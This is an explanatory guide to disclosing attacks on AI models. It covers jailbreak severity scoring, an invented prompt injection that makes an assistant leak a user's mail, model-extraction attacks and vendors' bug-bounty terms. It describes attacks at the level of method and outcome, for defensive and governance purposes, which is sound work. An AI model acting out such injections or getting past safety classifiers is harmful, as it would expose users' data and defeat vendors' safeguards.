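| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0: needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score: public, or as good as public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

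The similarity is obvious, and Tom's Hardware remarks on it but could not confirm whether Anthropic had a hand in the Forum's version.

These scales reflect success rates only indirectly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises Anthropic's criteria, under which a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high for ease of weaponisation. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of working within two tries, so two raters could reasonably score it differently. The record should therefore give the success rate alongside the score.

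Discoverability is an unusual axis because a group's own decision about what to publish changes the score. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0, but it gets the full score once the reporter publishes the instructions, even though the model hasn't changed. A group should therefore rate its finding at least twice, once for the current situation and once for each kind of release it is considering. The difference between those ratings roughly measures how much publication would add to the danger. However, a researcher who responsibly keeps quiet lowers the rating, which may lower the priority of the fix. A score of 0 is also right only if nobody else will find the technique, which nobody can guarantee.

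### The moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to show how capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the CJS level correspondingly high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

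For a disclosure decision, it is mostly right to rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help attackers can already get elsewhere. If they can get the same help from other tools, withholding the jailbreak protects hardly anyone. A rating made this way goes out of date, and it means little without its date and the list of tools the rater compared against. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the baseline problem as "an open question", and a published scale doesn't by itself answer it. Raters still have to decide whether a tool counts as available if it costs thousands of dollars or is sold only on criminal markets.

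The baseline also depends on how well other vendors protect their models. FAR.AI found that universal jailbreaks took little effort on two of the four leading models it tested. If those two can do a dangerous task as well as the others, a vendor with much better safeguards could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, since attackers can use a competitor's model instead. The argument is valid under this scale, but if every vendor used it, ratings would fall while the number of people able to mount a serious attack grew. The assessment should therefore also describe the harmful output in absolute terms, so that a reader can tell a trivial capability from a dangerous one that is common.

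The Forum's top score for capability gain, a 3, also depends on a comparison with the same model without its safeguards. Outside researchers rarely have access to such a model, so they usually can't confirm a 3. The vendor can, but it has the most to lose from a high rating.

### Adding up the scores

The axis scores are ordinal. A 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody has measured by how much. Adding the scores treats a point for ease of discovery as equal to a point for capability gain. On the Forum's 0-to-3 scale, a jailbreak with 3 for gain, 1 for scope and 0 for likelihood would total 4, the same as one with 1 for everything. A technique that gives a well-funded expert the unsafeguarded model would then tie with one that gives more people a slight advantage. The Forum presumably made its rule that capability gain limits the rest to prevent results like this.

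Adding the scores is a reasonable approach because expected harm is roughly impact multiplied by likelihood, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. If every point on every axis multiplied the expected harm by about the same factor, the total would track it well. Anthropic intends its levels to work roughly like a logarithmic scale, but its draft gives no data on whether the individual points behave that way. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try its framework on a range of jailbreaks, which could show whether different raters at least arrive at the same total.

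Evidence from software security gives some reason for caution about relying on the total score. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government no longer uses CVSS scores to set federal agencies' deadlines for repairing flaws, because the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Resilient Cyber also cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. That evidence concerns organisations with thousands of flaws to rank. A research group usually has a single finding and knows it well, so it can examine the individual scores behind the total, and it should record each one with a sentence of explanation.

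### 0DIN's formula

0DIN runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks and uses a formula to compare the submissions. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework* defines the score as

10 × (0.25BV + 0.15BM + 0.3RT + 0.3FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the attack affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of test subjects on which the attack works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the harmful output. Each runs from 0 to 1. For an attack that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, and works on 3 of 5 subjects with an average output quality of 80%, the inputs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.18 + 0.24) = 6.75.

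The formula is attractive because anyone with the inputs can recompute the score, which they can't do with a committee's rating of "high". Recomputing can also catch errors. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduced the formula, gives 6.77 as the result of a worked example whose terms add up to 6.93.

The score depends heavily on what the tester chose to count. The same post rates a jailbreak published by the security company HiddenLayer. 0DIN tried it on 15 models from seven vendors, and it affected nine models from five vendors. At the time, 0DIN capped the denominators at five vendors and ten models, so the shares of vendors and models affected became 1 and 0.9, and the score was 7.06. With the actual denominators, it would have been about 5.9. 0DIN reasonably used the caps to keep scores comparable while its list of models changed. It has since raised the model cap to 31, so old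 and new scores may not measure quite the same thing.

The formula also doesn't include a success rate. In the HiddenLayer example, 0DIN counted a model as affected if its best output reached 20% on the quality test, and it also used the best outputs to calculate fidelity. This gave 53% for the illegal-drug test, whereas averaging each affected model's typical result gives about 47%. The best result tends to improve with more attempts, so a tester can raise the score just by trying more often. 0DIN does require submissions to be reproducible across multiple runs, which excludes pure flukes but doesn't distinguish an attack that works occasionally from one that works every time.

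Finally, 0DIN leaves out the comparison with existing tools that dominates the other two scales. Its current test subjects are two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. A jailbreak that made many models recite that chapter word for word could earn a respectable score from 0DIN, but would count on Anthropic's scale as giving a cyberattacker no help. Both ratings could be right because the scales measure different things, so a record that quotes a score has to name the scale and its version.

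### When no scale fits

None of the three scales suits the invented data leak. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum wrote theirs for jailbreaks that unlock a model's help with cyberattacks. In the invented example, the attacker wants the user's data, which the assistant can access, rather than the model's expertise. A rater could stretch "capability gain" to cover the stolen data, but the attack does only one thing and would score zero for breadth. 0DIN's scale has no test for private data. With zeros for retargetability and fidelity, an attack would score at most 4 out of 10, even if it affected every vendor and every model.

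A low number would be badly misleading here, since an attack that works three times in ten on a popular assistant could expose many people. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum doesn't regard a zero as proof that a flaw is harmless, and refers such flaws to ordinary security ratings and the platform's own policies. That advice is sound for this case because CVSS already covers the loss of confidential data, whatever route the attacker took. Kumari reports that Microsoft takes a similar view and wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

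The consequences depend on the deployment, which the group may know only in part. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can operate a company's production systems. The same technique may cause very different damage in the two cases. The invented group can rate two or three typical setups separately, such as an assistant that sees only the shared document, one that can also read the user's mail, and one that can send messages without asking. It should mark which of these it tested and which it only reasoned about.

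OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. It covers risks such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber recommends developing a shared standard there, arguing that companies shouldn't own the scale that grades their own products. The author discloses being a founding member of the project. The worry about ownership is fair, but moving the scale there wouldn't end the companies' involvement, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the founding members.

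Vendors' ratings belong in the record because vendors know things that outsiders don't, including what their models can do without safeguards and how many customers use a given setup. The group can enter its own rating before it contacts the vendor, add the vendor's rating when it replies, and note which test or assumption accounts for any difference. If vendor A rates the invented leak "low" because its engineer saw five failures in five attempts, the group can check that reason against the arithmetic already in the file. If the reason is that few customers connect the assistant to their mail, that is new information, and the group may want to lower its own rating.

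The research team should rate the finding again if the model is updated, a sign emerges that criminals are using the attack, or somebody else publishes the same technique. It adds the new dated rating beside the old one.

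## Choosing what to release publicly and what to share privately

A severity rating applies to a whole finding, but a group can release the parts of a finding separately. These parts are the existence of the flaw, the method, the code, the exact prompts, the harmful outputs, the names of affected products, the success rates and the defences. For each one, the group has to decide whether to publish it, give it on request to researchers the group has vetted, share it only with vendors and officials, or keep it private.

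In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks against eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Because a group can publish withheld material later but can't recall what it has published, they treated every release decision as irreversible and judged their material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For each kind of harm, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it could be, whether the content had a lawful use, whether attackers lacked information or physical materials, and how sophisticated those attackers were likely to be.

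### Deciding item by item

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be hazardous, but a general idea may be enough for a capable person to cause harm. Drawing attention to a known danger can also increase the risk, because an adversary has many options and doesn't know which are best. In attack research, prompts and code are specific data, the method is an idea, and naming a product or reporting a success rate mainly draws attention.

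The existence of a flaw is usually the safest thing to publish, and publishing it lets users take precautions. Bostrom warns, however, that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. If the flaw is new and users can't do anything about it yet, the group has a good reason to tell only vendors and officials at first. The record should state what users could do with the warning.

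A group can choose how much detail to publish about its method. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents a class of attack but leaves out significant details of the algorithm, along with all code and attack strings. The record should list such omissions for later readers.

Either the code or the prompts can be more dangerous to release, depending on which saves an attacker more work. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) promises to publish the complete prompt from its experiments but not the automation code, because the code would make the attack much easier to repeat at scale. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds its exact prompts because the wording could help attackers more than it helps research, even though the general strategies were already in the literature.

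Code that only measures results is easier to release than attack code. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) publishes its testing software and analysis scripts but withholds the full attack suites until the archival version of the paper is public. That date doesn't depend on whether the vulnerabilities have been fixed, so a group that copies this policy should check for fixes before it releases the attacks.

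Maple and colleagues had another reason to keep their prompts private. Developers could train models on published prompts and score well without making the models safer. This reason concerns the quality of the measurement, so the record should list it separately from the risk of misuse. It can apply as long as the benchmark is in use, even if a fix has made the prompts harmless.

Harmful outputs rarely need to be published in full, because readers mostly need just enough to see that the attack worked. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak of GPT-5.4, prints two or three steps from answers of 500 to 600 words. It paraphrases the weapons example, leaving out specific dimensions and materials. Fixing the model doesn't make weapon instructions less usable, so a group may have to withhold them permanently, even if it publishes the prompts after the fix.

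Naming a vulnerable product warns its customers but also tells attackers what to target. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which covers security reviews of public software projects, withholds a project's name if nobody has fixed or acknowledged the flaw, and restores it when the disclosure status permits. Anonymity is harder to maintain for AI products because there are few leading ones and a distinctive feature may identify the vendor. The record should note which details the group removed to prevent identification.

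Attack success rates can be sensitive or too uncertain to publish. Maple and colleagues published each model's overall success rate and the rate for each kind of harm pooled across models, but not each model's rate for each kind of harm. Their automated judge made more errors than they had aimed for, and they had only 24 base prompts per kind of harm. If each prompt counted as one attempt, an observed rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 69%, before allowing for the judge's errors.

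They plan to publish more detailed results once they can give margins of error, but for weapons capable of mass harm they expect to publish only pooled figures. They expect to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation because child-safety experts advised them that organisations responding to such abuse would find the figures valuable. Both subjects are extremely serious, so the difference in treatment came from who could use the information and for what.

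Defences are usually worth publishing, but knowing a filter's exact rules can help an attacker evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could study the threat. When its makers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A group can publish the principle of a defence and share the exact rules only with the people who will run it.

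### Arguments for openness and for withholding

A private report reaches the vendors a research group knows about, while publication also reaches other researchers, companies that build on the model, and vendors the group overlooked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the public benchmark JailbreakBench, notes that developers can train models on jailbreak strings to make them more robust. But vendors can also do this with strings they receive privately, and the JailbreakBench team shared its material with leading AI companies before publishing, so public strings mainly help smaller developers and academics.

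Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that defenders need to hear of threats quickly because other duties slow them down. They cite the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This is a good reason to warn people promptly, but also to withhold whatever makes an attack quick to use, since many defenders can't install a fix within a day.

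Secrecy achieves little if attackers can find the method themselves. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* makes this argument about its own jailbreak, which needs only ordinary access to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that criminals already get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. Bostrom writes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable.

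Some attacks are much harder to rediscover than others, however, and a group can test this. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes such a test, in which experienced research engineers were observed trying to implement the attack from the public paper, and concludes that it would take substantial further research and development. This is much better evidence than a general claim about obscurity, but it applies only to people with similar skills and tools. The group should therefore record how experienced the engineers were, how long they spent, and whether they had an AI coding agent, since an attacker probably will have one.

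Withholding code makes results hard to check. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports that an earlier benchmark produced believable numbers despite subtle defects. Outsiders would struggle to find such errors without the code. Conferences also press for release. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) publishes its attack templates and cites the open-science policy of ACM CCS, a leading security conference.

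Private replication answers much of this objection. The Boundary Point team tested two companies' systems, and both companies reproduced the attack with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Ideally, at least one replicator is independent of both the vendor and any research partner, because a vendor has an interest in how the result looks and a partner may share the original team's assumptions. The record should include who repeated the test, what they received and what success rate they found.

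### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions for judging whether publication will help attackers or defenders more. It helps attackers more if they couldn't have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to apply it. It helps defenders more if the knowledge is new to them, more people will work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can spread easily. Publishing software flaws often favours defenders, because a patch usually takes only weeks, removes the flaw and is easy to distribute.

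"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively suggests that publishing AI research helps defenders less, relative to attackers, than disclosing software vulnerabilities does. Its main examples are faked voices and machine-written news, which exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no company can patch. An attack on a model is closer to a software flaw because somebody can usually change the product, so the paper's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to research on such attacks.

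Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in the "Goldilocks zone". For a working jailbreak prompt, this group is very large, because using the prompt may take no more skill than copying text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. If the reports are right, some dangerous people want this help but don't all know how to get it, and a working prompt would help them far more than a general description.

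Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and to disregard the argument that another group will soon publish the same result anyway, since every group could use that excuse. Researchers should still estimate how likely attackers are to discover the result on their own.

For defenders, a fix to a hosted model is easy to roll out, but it often only lowers the attack's success rate, so the condition that a good solution exists is harder to meet. A private report also gives the vendor most of what it needs, so publishing the prompts adds little to that vendor's defence. On balance, the conditions favour publishing the method once the vendor has made the attack much harder, but seldom favour publishing working prompts or attack code while the attack still sometimes succeeds.

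### A documented case from 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an extraction attack in detail but withholds one set of numbers. The attack recovered the final layer of some commercial language models through the vendors' APIs. It also revealed a model's width, which vendors kept secret and which often correlates with total size. Extracting the final layer of two older OpenAI models cost less than $20.

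The team's post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on production services. They implemented it in November, and in December they notified the vendors of every service they knew to be vulnerable and of several others where a variant might work. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting its models' parameters, then checked the results with the company and deleted the data.

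After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited users' ability to combine two request options that had made the attack cheap. The attack became considerably more expensive but remained possible. The team then published the method, its costs and a list of possible defences.

The paper includes the widths of three older OpenAI models because the company had retired them and the figures could no longer do harm. The team agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the widths of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models. They also decided not to extract those models' final layers, to keep the weights secure, and only estimated what the extraction would cost. They marked the missing widths in their results and explained that OpenAI had requested the omission.

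The numbers didn't stay entirely secret, because Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports their tests on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February, before OpenAI's fix. Their raw estimate of the model's width was 4,600 to 4,650, but they thought this was too high and guessed 4,096. They also judged that publication would do more good than harm, because customers could use the technique to detect changes to a model, and the width alone wouldn't let a competitor recover the final layer.

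Carlini and colleagues' decision to withhold the GPT-3.5 numbers still looks sound. They had tested the method on open models whose widths anyone can check, so other researchers lost little. The public got a guess from Finlayson's group, but not a figure that OpenAI had confirmed. The parallel discovery also supports Carlini and colleagues' argument that attackers were likely to find such a simple weakness whether or not anyone reported it, which is one reason to keep embargoes short. The 2024 fixes dealt with one attack, and researchers have since found others. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) describes a paper whose method recovered hidden reasoning from proprietary models.

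### Open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues could wait for the vendors to change their services before publishing, but a private fix to an open-weight model can't reach existing copies. Maple and colleagues gave the developers of their eight models 14 days' notice. That is enough time to respond to the results, but not to protect people who already run the models. The researchers' decision to withhold the attacks didn't depend on a repair date.

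A public warning is especially valuable here. People who run the model can act on it if it describes a defence they can add themselves, such as a filter or a limit on the data the model can read. The group should therefore test at least one such defence before publishing, and record how well it worked and on which version.

How much the details help an attacker depends on the kind of attack. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to weaken its refusals, so a jailbreak prompt may add little. Publishing a prompt injection can be more dangerous, because it targets people who use products built on the model, and the attacker can't retrain those products. Before releasing prompts or code, the group should test whether the attack works on hosted models and notify their vendors if it does.

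No fix will end the need for secrecy, so each withheld item needs a review date. At the review, the group can check whether people still use the affected version and whether someone else has published the attack.

### Vetted access

Sharing material with selected researchers lets them check a result without making a working attack public. The selection criteria matter a great deal, but the published ones can be very vague. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* offers its code to "qualified researchers" with "a legitimate research purpose". *ADVERSA* offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" and directs people who want the full material to the author. Applicants can't tell from these phrases whether they will qualify, and nobody could easily show later that a group had applied its criteria unfairly.

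*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a plan to share its collection with "bona fide researchers" for defensive purposes, such as measuring how often models refuse harmful requests. The maintainers of its four source collections have 14 days to review the release before access opens. However, two of those sources had already published their prompts under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them. Restricting access can't keep those prompts from an attacker, though it makes the combined collection less convenient to obtain.

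Authors who vet applicants themselves have a conflict of interest, because they can refuse a critic who might find an error. It is better for someone outside the project, such as a university research office or a coordinator, to decide or hear appeals. MLCommons shares its attacks, responses and scoring records only with authorised auditors and researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations. That review is a useful check, although a member isn't fully independent of the consortium.

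Under a workable rule, the group would ask applicants who they are, who can confirm it, what question they want to answer and how they will store the material. The group should then provide the smallest set of files needed to answer the question. It shouldn't require a university post, which would shut out independent researchers with good track records.

Every copy adds to the risk of a leak. If each of fifty recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For the most dangerous material, the group can run an applicant's tests on its own machines and send back only the results.

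The access log should have an entry for every request, with the date, the applicant, the items requested, who decided and why. If the group grants the request, it should add a hash of the files it sent, the conditions the recipient accepted, and the date by which the recipient must delete the copy. It should log refusals just as carefully, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has been turning away its critics. The log contains personal information, so the group should restrict access to it and publish only the numbers of requests and approvals.

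### Decision table

These starting points are for a serious finding that isn't yet public. The last column lists what to add to the usual name, date and reasons.

| Item | Starting point | Reasons to change it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Public, as a general warning | Vendors and officials only, if the flaw is new and users can't yet protect themselves | What users can do with the warning; closest public match |
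| Method | Vendors and officials only until the attack is much harder, then public | Public sooner if attackers already use it; fewer details if it is hard to rediscover and no good defence exists | Details left out; any attempt to rebuild the attack from the public text |
| Code | Measurement code public; attack code for vetted researchers | Attack code for vendors and officials only, if it makes large-scale abuse cheap | What each file does; who has a copy; who replicated the result |
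| Exact prompts | Vendors first, then vetted researchers | Public if they no longer work on any known product, or add nothing to public material | Products and versions tested; whether the reason is misuse or protecting a benchmark |
| Harmful outputs | Short, redacted examples public; the rest withheld | Withhold everything if even an excerpt would help an attacker or expose a person | What the group removed; where it stores the originals, or when it deleted them |
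| Names of affected products | Vendors and officials only until a fix or the publication date | Public sooner if customers can protect themselves; withheld longer if naming one product exposes others | Who asked for anonymity; details that could reveal the name |
| Success rates | Public, with the number of attempts and a margin of error | Pooled across products if individual rates would direct attackers to the weakest one | The full counts, even if the public figure is pooled |
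| Defences | Public | Exact filter rules for vendors and operators only, if publishing them would help attackers evade the filter | Test results, versions and remaining success rate |

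## How AI providers receive reports of attacks

Plans for releasing a serious finding usually start with sharing some of it with the vendor. That works only if the vendor has a channel for reports and accepts that kind of finding. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and found that many have no channel, and that most of those that mention jailbreaks refuse reports of them. They found no earlier systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI flaws.

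### What the written policies contain

Piao and colleagues took their sample of 264 companies from Gartner, a market research company that lists products in nine AI-related categories. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so Gartner has a commercial reason to keep them complete. The sample includes developers of leading models, makers of generative AI applications and suppliers of tools for building models, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

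For each company, the team looked for a policy in its security.txt file (a standard file with instructions for reporting a flaw), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found a policy or contact for 168 companies and neither for 96. They sorted the text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, response times and safe harbour.

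Forty-eight of the companies mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two authors independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One author labelled the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

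Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no channel for reports, 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an email address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, compared with 48% of the companies that develop models. Only 8% of those developers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. A group that attacks a leading chatbot can therefore usually report the attack to its developer, but may struggle to reach the smaller companies whose products depend on the same model. Piao and colleagues recommend that those companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use.

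Vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws accepted some kinds far more often than others. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all 9 policies that mentioned it, model extraction in 9 of 10, prompt injection in 10 of 14, harmful output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. The jailbreak figure (27%) is based on so few policies that it would rise to 45% if two more of the 11 vendors accepted jailbreaks. It also excludes the great majority of vendors, whose policies don't mention jailbreaks.

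When vendors defined a flaw by the security goal it violates, such as keeping one customer's data from another, they put it in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. A report therefore does well to open with the outcome. "A stranger's document can make the assistant send out the user's mail" is more likely to reach the right team than "we found a prompt injection", even though both describe the same flaw.

Of the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI, 67% offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the 120 whose policies didn't. That is about 54 vendors in total, or a fifth of the sample. Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to include a response timeline (65% against 31%). Mentioning AI probably didn't cause these differences, because companies with well-developed policies are likely to mention AI and make these commitments too. Disclosure rules were only slightly more common in policies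 that mentioned AI (56% against 50%). Many policies have none, so a research group often has to propose its own terms for publication.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors (17%) as proactive because they explain how researchers should report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and describe what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to the lists in their ordinary policies. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, exclude AI issues from their bounties but provide another way to report them without payment, such as a form or an email address.

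The policies of 115 vendors (44%) don't address AI flaws, but these vendors may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Forty-nine of these vendors host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include AI categories. A researcher who selects the right category may still not know whether the vendor will accept the report.

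The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are classed as restrictive, a label that overstates the industry's hostility. Ninety-six have no reporting channel, perhaps because many are young companies with few security staff. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI, and one of those, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

A study of written policies can't show whether vendors answer reports, fix flaws or keep their promises. It also can't cover private programmes, and Piao and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may handle AI flaws through internal testing or under general terms. Their sample leaves out niche vendors that Gartner doesn't list. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI had no bounty for prompt injections when data collection ended in August 2025, but it has one now. The study is therefore a good guide to the industry as a whole, but not to what a particular vendor will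 accept today.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate routes for reporting security flaws, prompt injections, biological jailbreaks and other problems with what its models produce. The November 2025 version of its Security Bug Bounty rules excludes jailbreaks and other content issues unless they have a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. Researchers can report the excluded issues through an online form, but OpenAI doesn't pay for these reports. The company may reward academic research on model safety in a few cases, and invites researchers to send in their papers.

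OpenAI's bounty rules extend safe harbour to research on model issues, even though the bounty doesn't pay for it. The rules also take precedence over OpenAI's other agreements if they conflict. This helps jailbreak researchers, whose tests may otherwise break the company's usage policies.

In return, researchers must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do so within 90 days of receiving the report, but publishing without authorisation breaks the rules even after that. The rules make no exception for warning another vendor whose system has the same weakness, so a group should ask for written permission first.

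OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, covers technical vulnerabilities but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of these vulnerabilities within three business days and to work out a disclosure timeline with the researcher once a fix or sufficient mitigation is ready. It generally won't reserve a CVE number for a flaw on its own servers, so a group that attacks a hosted product may have no public identifier to cite, even if OpenAI confirms the flaw.

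OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse risks that don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers third-party prompt injections that make a victim's agent (an assistant that can act for its user) do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time.

The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some serious attacks. A small test can also wrongly place an attack above or below it. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times about 38% of the time. A group whose result falls just below the threshold can run more attempts and report them all. It can also seek a case-by-case reward from OpenAI, which requires a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy.

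According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so the same confidentiality requirement probably applies. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply to join and sign an NDA.

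OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the earlier round, asked for a single prompt that would get all five of its biological questions answered in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its NDA covered every prompt, completion, finding and communication.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes base bounties of up to $100,000 for exceptional critical security findings, twice the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. A reliable demonstration can increase the payment because it helps engineers isolate the fault and shows when an attacker could exploit it.

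### Anthropic

The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bug bounty policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but the company asks researchers to email reports of these with enough detail to replicate them. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. An injection that makes a coding tool run a command is probably a flaw in the product, while one that only changes the model's answer is probably a content issue. A research group that isn't sure can email the company before testing.

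Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to take no legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith under its policy. Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise of no legal action protects someone who tests for a jailbreak and emails the result. OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point.

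Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell the public or any third party that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Researchers are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services. The safest reading is that they may tell another company about the weakness in its own product, without revealing that Claude has it too.

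Anthropic and OpenAI refuse safe harbour to researchers who make threats or attach conditions to a report. Telling a vendor when the group plans to publish is ordinary practice, but offering to delay publication in return for payment could look like extortion. It is best to state the planned date plainly and not discuss a reward in the same message.

Two of Anthropic's other rules affect the disclosure record. Researchers may not retain data they collect from its systems, so a group should test with its own accounts and dummy data, and describe any accidental access without keeping the content. Flaws reported before a policy update remain subject to the old version, so the group should save a copy of the policy on the day it reports. Identifying the right policy can take some care, because Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and moved reports to the bounty, while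 its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) describes the arrangements separately.

### Two sets of rules for Claude jailbreaks

Anthropic has two further programmes that accept jailbreaks, on very different terms. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models, and yields detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign an NDA. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful test questions and free access to a version of the latest model for authorised testing.

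Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any details of the classifiers. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit, so it can publish a finding that the participant who discovered it can't discuss.

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. They describe the programme as unpaid, but El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a Spanish security blog post, calls it a bounty and refers to rewards.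 Anthropic's announcement confirms the programme but doesn't set out these terms, so a researcher should check the programme's rules before relying on either account.

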